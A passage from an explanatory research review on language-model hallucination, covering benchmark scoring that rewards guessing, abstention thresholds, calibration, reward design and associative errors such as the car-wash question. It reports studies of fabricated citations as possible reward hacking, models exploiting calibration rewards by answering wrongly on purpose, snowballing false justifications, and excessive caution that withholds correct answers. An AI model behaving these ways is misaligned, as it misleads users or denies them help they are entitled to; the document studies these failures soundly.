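| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by another language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Under its scoring instructions, a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

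The ten tests are a small but influential sample. One of the four leaderboards is part of HELM, a much larger collection that includes some questions whose correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Some developers also report other measures. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score", the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can solve the problem, because a model that guesses less will still lose points on all the other tests.

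Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error only measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have perfect calibration.

### Error penalties and open rubrics

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

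p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstain otherwise. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which gives two-thirds.) Without a penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

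A reward for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scale into the first scale.

India's JEE entrance examination and earlier versions of the American SAT used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring in the question itself, and doing this in mainstream tests instead of special ones. They call a question that states its scoring an open rubric. When tests hide their penalties, a cautious model does well on one test and badly on another, and no imperfect model is best on all of them. Stating the penalty could allow one model to be best at every threshold, by guessing when there is no penalty for errors and holding back when the penalty is large.

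### A test with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating how answers are scored would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. In the method they tried, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

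The table gives mean scores without and with this consistency check. With no penalty, the score is simply accuracy.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
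| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

GPT-5's accuracy, shown in the first column, fell from 0.49 to 0.42 with the check, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check even though it removed most of the errors. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%.

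When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every score, including accuracy. But abstaining would have been pointless at zero penalty, so the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. GPT-5's rise from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore shows that a second attempt helps slightly, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

The second column also shows that a penalty favors the check even when the question does not mention the penalty. The open rubric also gives the model a chance to adjust. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was unstated and 0.18 when the question stated it. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to make its best guess, so it had been declining some questions that it could answer.

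The models abstained more after all but one of the increases in the stated threshold, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, so the models were overconfident by the standard stated in the question.

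A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how accuracy can hide a large difference in errors.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the questions don't state how answers are scored, the older o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are told that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. The share of questions it answers rises by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answers correctly rises by only 6, so roughly one in ten of the added guesses is right. GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining the questions it was likely to get wrong.

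### Whether models apply the stated threshold

An open rubric works only if a model can follow it, and small open models seem unable to. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

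With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, lowering abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never lead to more answers. For one version, the model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge for themselves whether their answers were correct, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

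The frontier models responded better, and capability or training may explain the difference. But Moon's results show that a change of wording can produce a high abstention rate, so a high rate is poor evidence that a model has estimated its chance of being correct.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and withheld answers whose probability was below the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9 reduced the share of questions answered from 46% to 17% and then 4%, and increased the share of those answers that were right from 71% to 82% and then 89%. The method was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another at a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than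 abstaining every time would have.

### Calibration before and after post-training

If post-training rewards guessing, it might also disturb a model's probabilities. GPT-4's calibration worsened with reinforcement learning, and more recent models show a similar change after post-training. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On MMLU, the error was 0.061 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 0.136 for the assistant version, with almost the same accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rose from 0.036 to 0.210 even though accuracy improved from 71% to 78%.

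Preference training seems to cause much of this overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. That method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In all four model families Moon studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose during preference training by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

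The rise in Moon's models looks like a general sharpening of the probabilities. Adjusting the temperature removed most of it, and the probabilities separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. The rise also didn't come with more reckless guessing, since all four families scored better under the stated penalty after preference training.

Poorer calibration is weak evidence that training and tests reward guessing, because even an assistant that abstained whenever it should would be miscalibrated as a predictor of text. Multiple-choice tests also offer no option to abstain, so they cannot show whether a model has learned to guess.

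### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Instruction tuning may encourage false answers even without a grader. If the example responses contain facts that the base model never learned, training on them could teach the model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

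The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions was highest, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on other questions. Across all the runs, a linear formula fitted test accuracy closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·(share of examples that were known and learned) − 8.3·(share that were unknown and learned)

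Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy on new questions from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. The model also began to give wrong answers to questions that the base model had answered reliably, and its accuracy on these fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training on facts that the base model sometimes got right barely lowered accuracy on new questions (43.6% to 43.2%).

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy with the model required to answer every question, so their experiment cannot show whether the model would have abstained if allowed. The experiment does show that post-training can increase errors through imitation alone. Changing the tests would not fix this, but stopping training early or removing unfamiliar facts from the training examples would help.

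### Invented citations

Post-trained models also invent references far more often than base models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

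A grader who does not check references might reward fabricated ones. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, not on whether the citations existed, and it scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more. However, contrary to a preregistered prediction, fabrication did not rise most on the questions where it was most tempting. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that has only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

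### Changing the reward in training

Several researchers have done this for factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with each of two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

The training method compares several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Under the two-level reward, an abstention gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so it becomes less likely if any other response is correct, and nothing changes if the others are all wrong. Under the three-level reward, an abstention gets a higher reward than a wrong answer but a lower one than a correct answer, so training can make abstaining more or less likely.

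The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
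| Qwen2.5-7B, two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This comparison is the most direct evidence for the incentive view, because only the reward differed. The two-level reward improved accuracy and almost eliminated abstention, but errors rose by about 10 percentage points and answers did not become much more reliable. The share of Llama's attempted answers that were correct stayed close to 37% with the two-level reward and rose to 60% with the three-level reward. The three-level reward also lowered accuracy somewhat, as the theory predicts.

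Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar side effect in mathematical training, where standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Including 10% unanswerable problems in the training data restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The models also became better at declining factual questions.

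*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty of 1 builds in a threshold of 0.5, so a user who needs 0.9 would need a different model. It proposes training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. This may be hard to achieve. When Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not been trained on and at which it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two removed most of these reversals, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt still made the model answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

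### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

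p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. At that point it equals p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model cannot gain reward by giving a worse answer to improve its calibration.

Not every measure of calibration has this property. If the second term were the logarithmic score, an honest answer would have an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of exploitation in practice. Under rewards that allowed it, accuracy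 generally fell, and models often abstained to guarantee that their answer was wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
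| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone reduced the calibration error on the training task but increased it on six other tests. The combined reward reduced it on both the training task and the other tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21. The model also still answers every question, so a user or another program has to decide which answers to trust.

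### Unstated stakes, excessive caution and unnoticed errors

People rarely tell an assistant how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the right penalty depends on the context. An invented acronym does little harm, while an overstated elevator capacity could be dangerous. Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust to stakes it has been told about. Judging the stakes from an ordinary question is a separate skill, and testing it would require scores that reflect the harm in each case. Dividing responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out intermediate ones, such as giving the season of a birthday when the model is unsure of the exact date.

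Penalties can also make a model too cautious, so error rates should be read alongside the number of correct answers. Wei and colleagues tested one alternative method that trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply "I don't know" to questions it had missed in all 256 attempts. Wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but correct ones also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. Moon tested several models, including OLMo 3 7B, which declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5 when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. When forced to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 correct answers.

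*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that incentives cannot be the cause of confident errors because a language model only generates text and "does not choose between answering and not answering". But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make a model more or less likely to write it. Wei and colleagues showed that a suitable reward makes a model abstain more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

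The objection is stronger for errors made without any sign of doubt. If a model estimates a 95% chance that a false answer is true, it should give the answer even at a penalty of 9. Such errors seem to be common. After the consistency check, GPT-5 still answered about 14% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 20%. The model had judged its two answers to each of these questions consistent, so the first one passed the check. A penalty could lead a model to withhold such answers only if the model had some other way to tell them from its correct ones.

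## The view that models follow common associations instead of the question

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, guessing cannot easily explain the error. One explanation is that a pattern common in the training text leads the model to that answer. On this view, a model can have all the facts it needs and still err, because the pattern affects its answer more than the one detail in the question that calls for a different answer. The model then both states the wrong answer flatly and assigns it a high probability, and teaching it more facts would not correct the error.

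### Unlikely answers and reversed facts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted errors of this kind from how language models are trained. They reasoned that a system built to predict internet text would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

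One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

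| Task and what varied | GPT-4's accuracy, common or likely case | GPT-4's accuracy, rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher (likelihood of the answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words (likelihood of the answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (how common the variant is) | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 (likelihood of the input) | 21% | 11% |

The first two rows are the best evidence, because the task stays the same and only the likelihood of the correct answer changes. By contrast, GPT-4 may have done worse on the rare form of Pig Latin simply because it had seen fewer examples of it.

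A related weakness is that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. When a prompt reversed the order used in training, the correct completion was no more likely than random words. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to one-way associations between sequences of words.

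The training objective makes a large difference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. More text alone does not solve the problem, because many facts are rare. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which greatly improved results on reversal tasks.

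The reversal curse is relevant because it shows that a model can produce a fact in response to one cue and not another, although no common wrong answer competes with the right one. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. Researchers have since tested for similar errors in ordinary questions.

### A theory of competing associations

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a simple theory of how a frequent association can win. They treat answering as two steps. The model identifies a key, which is a feature of the prompt that suggests what kind of problem it is, and then retrieves a task that goes with the key. It weighs many such pairs at once:

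P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

Here z is the prompt, y is an answer, and the sum runs over all pairs of a key k and a task t. Each pair has a prior weight π(k, t), which is its frequency in the pretraining text.

Suppose that the right pair (kᵣ, tᵣ) leads to the right answer yᵣ, and that a more frequent shortcut pair (kₛ, tₛ) leads to a wrong answer yₛ. The theorem is

P(yₛ | z) / P(yᵣ | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(kᵣ, tᵣ)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(yᵣ | z; kᵣ, tᵣ)] ≳ 1

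where ≳ means "at least approximately". It requires three assumptions:

1. Only the two keys matter, and the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight.
2. For a given key, only the two tasks matter, and the prompt does not change their relative weight either.
3. Each pair almost never leads to the other pair's answer, and the shortcut leads to its own answer at least as reliably as the right pair does.

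Under the third assumption, each answer gets nearly all its probability from its own pair. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities is therefore the ratio of the pairs' weights given the prompt, times the ratio of how reliably each pair leads to its answer. Under the first two assumptions, the pairs' frequencies can replace these weights. The published proof also drops a factor that depends on how often the two tasks occur with each key. If that factor were well below 1, the shortcut's answer might not be the more probable one.

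Suppose a user wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The distance is the shortcut key, because text about short distances usually mentions walking. The right key is the car wash, which should lead the model to check what the errand requires. If the distance pair were 20 times as frequent as the car wash pair, and each pair always led to its own answer, "walk" would be 20 times as probable as "drive".

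The other example describes an important modern physicist who did not devise special relativity and asks a model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The correct answer is Fermi, but text about special relativity nearly always credits Einstein, so a model may retrieve that association and overlook the "not". Hu and colleagues use this question only as an illustration and give no error rate for it.

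The first assumption is implausible if taken literally, because it means nothing else in the prompt can make the car wash count for more than the distance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned which key matters from texts containing both. They offer a looser version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide each pair's weight by at most B. The model is then sure to follow the shortcut only if the shortcut is more than B² times as frequent. With a ratio of 20, the model will follow it if B is 4 but may not if B is 5. The theory's predictions therefore depend on how strongly the decisive detail counts, which has to be measured.

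### How much the decisive detail counts

The car-wash question spread on social media in February 2026. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered "drive" every time, while 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said "drive". In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

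In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much needing the car at a car wash affects a model's choice between walking and driving there. They recorded the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive" in seven open models at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell with distance along similar curves for both trips, but the car wash curve was lower. The average gap between the curves ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across the models, so the need for the car multiplied the odds of driving by between about 7 and 24,000. Even so, six of the seven models favored walking to the car wash at 100 meters and switched to driving only between 200 meters and 3 kilometers, whereas a model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favor driving at every distance.

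These results contradict the strict form of the first assumption, because the prompt clearly shifts the choice. They fit the looser version well, because the distance and the need for the car both contribute to the decision. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

A model can therefore answer correctly because it generally favors the cautious option. To test for this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes a hidden requirement and reverses the best choice. The table shows how often people and some of the models chose the option that would meet the requirement.

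| | Requirement present | Requirement absent |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

All ten models in the study applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed a real one. This is evidence against a simple version of the association view, which predicts that most errors will follow the tempting shortcut. Excessive caution could also be a learned association, but the theory does not predict when it will override the shortcut. The simple version fits the results better when an object has to be present, as in the car wash scenario. The models met the requirement in 73% of trials in those scenarios, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of scenario.

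Newer models do well on the original question. Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, later recorded one answer each from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and all four chose driving. Claude Fable 5 also chose driving in another Opper test, and called the question "a classic trick question". The question may have been in the newer models' training text, so their success is weak evidence of how well they would answer less famous questions.

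Changing the prompt can also help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the question from 0% to 85% by making it set out the situation and the goal before concluding. Adding details such as the car's model and parking place raised accuracy only to 30%. But the right answer to this question is always "drive", so the gain could reflect better reasoning or just more caution. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, using the paired scenarios, and found a reliable improvement in only one of the 12 comparisons.

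### Similar scientists

Hu and colleagues tested their theory with TrapQA, a two-part set of questions. The first part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The researchers compared the profiles of 9,090 scientists, with names removed, and kept the most similar 0.01% of pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that broadly fit both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten.

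The prompt contained either the two names alone or the names with both full profiles, and the models could not search the web. In separate conversations, the models also answered a yes-or-no question about the decisive fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein received the prize. "Low" and "high" in the table refer to the amount of reasoning.

| Model | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Errors (names only) when both facts were right | Share of names-only errors with both facts right |
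|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 61% |
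| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55% |

Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions. More reasoning greatly reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference for the other two models. The models made many of their errors with high confidence. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, for example, reported an average confidence of 85 out of 100 for both its right and wrong answers.

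The last column is the main evidence that the models had the facts but failed to use them. It probably overstates how often this happened, because a model can answer a yes-or-no fact question correctly by chance. If every wrong answer to a fact question was a coin toss, about as many answers were right by luck. The number of errors with only one fact right then roughly estimates how many errors with both facts right involved a lucky guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the high setting, made 107 errors with one fact right and 66 with both right, so luck could account for all 66. Gemini, at the low setting, made 16 errors with one fact right and 57 with both right, so luck leaves most of the 57 unexplained. The estimate is crude because some wrong answers come from false beliefs rather than guesses.

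A model that knows both facts may still fail to recall them during a comparison. The reversal curse shows how much recall can depend on the cue, and a biography with two candidates is a different cue from a direct question about one person's prize. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included the profiles, so the models could apply the decisive detail when given the facts. This suggests that the difficulty was recall. A strong competing association could interfere with recall, but a weakly learned fact would produce the same result.

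Hu and colleagues could not measure how often the relevant associations occur in the training data, but they checked whether the models simply favored famous names, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the low setting, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are more specific, such as an association between a person and an award. But gaps in knowledge could also explain the pattern, because models tend to have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily.

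### Everyday questions and the choice of test items

The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions in which a tempting action fails to meet a practical requirement. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat 36.4%. These errors are better evidence for the association view than the errors about scientists, because the prompt contains the decisive detail and the rest is common knowledge.

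The error rates do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, since the researchers built the questions around strong word associations. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, selected their questions even more strictly. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, but that include numbers that suggest a calculation. They kept the questions a strong model failed and rewrote the ones it answered correctly to make the problem harder to notice. The 12 models tested avoided the trap in between 8.8% (MiniMax-M2.7) and 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of cases. Selecting questions this way overstates how common failures are, but it is a reasonable way to study why they happen.

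Wu and colleagues then returned to cases in which four of the models had recognized the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the original task, each model answered soundly in over 90% of these cases. The models clearly knew the fact, but they had already shown this by recognizing the problem, so the result doesn't show what they knew in the cases where they noticed nothing. Li, Krishnan and Padman found in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) that a simple classifier can sometimes detect a hidden requirement in a model's internal activations even when the model ignores it.

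### Why these errors barely affect the average loss

Following a common association is usually a good way to predict text. Suppose people in a text choose between walking and driving a short distance, and the next word is "walk" 99 times out of 100 and "drive" once, when the errand requires a car. A model that ignores the errand and gives "walk" a probability of 0.99 every time has an average loss of 0.056 nats on that word. A model that recognized every exception could reduce that loss to zero. But if such a choice comes up once in 100,000 tokens, the improvement would lower the overall loss by less than a millionth of a nat per token.

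The model that ignores the errand gives walking a probability of 0.99, and it is perfectly calibrated because walking is right 99% of the time. On every exception, it gives that same probability to the wrong answer, so it would score zero on a test made up entirely of exceptions. Learning the exceptions would still lower the training loss slightly, so the errors are not necessarily permanent.

### Snowballing

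A model's own output can also lead it to follow a common pattern. In most text, the sentences after a claim support it, so a model that starts with a wrong answer tends to continue with reasons for it. Suppose a model is asked whether 211 is prime and begins with "No". The natural next step is to give two factors, so it might write that 211 is 13 × 17, although that product is 221. In a separate conversation, the same model might correctly identify that equation as false.

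In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used the term "snowballing" for when a model gives a wrong answer and then makes false claims to explain it. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often did this. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so many of the false claims did not come from a lack of knowledge. A model that works through a problem before answering avoids committing to a conclusion too early, but a mistake in its working can also lead it to make further false claims.

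*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in longer factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It divided the risk of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim by the risk after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this effect arises because a model may know little about an entire topic. In answers with both kinds of claim, which partly controls for this, the ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.71. The ratio also rises when errors after supported claims become rarer, so a higher ratio does not mean that larger models make more errors. Neighboring claims may also concern the same poorly known detail, in which case the first error need not have caused the second.

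## Do models register their own errors internally?

ChatGPT could identify most of the false claims it had made to explain its wrong answers, and models in the TrapQA experiment sometimes answered correctly when asked separately about the underlying facts. These results suggest that a model can contain information about its errors that does not show in its answers. If a model has this information, developers could train it to act on it, or use other software to withhold doubtful answers. A model without it can't learn to abstain on the right questions under any scoring rule, and removing its errors will require knowledge it lacks.

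Researchers have tested three separate claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The weakest is that some measurable signal, such as the model's activations or the spread of its answers, differs between right and wrong answers. A stronger claim is that the model uses this signal when it answers or abstains. The third is that the signal tracks truth rather than something that often accompanies it, such as how familiar the subject is.

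Most of these studies score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 that catches 80% of the errors will also flag 38% of the correct answers.

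### Asking the model about its answers

The simplest way to test this is to ask a model whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True", which they called P(True). This probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and story completion. It did so better in larger models, and better still when the prompt also showed other answers that the model had sampled. Judging their own answers was harder for the models than judging statements from elsewhere, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

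The same researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often their sampled answers would be correct. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the models could partly distinguish the mathematics, programming and story questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint.

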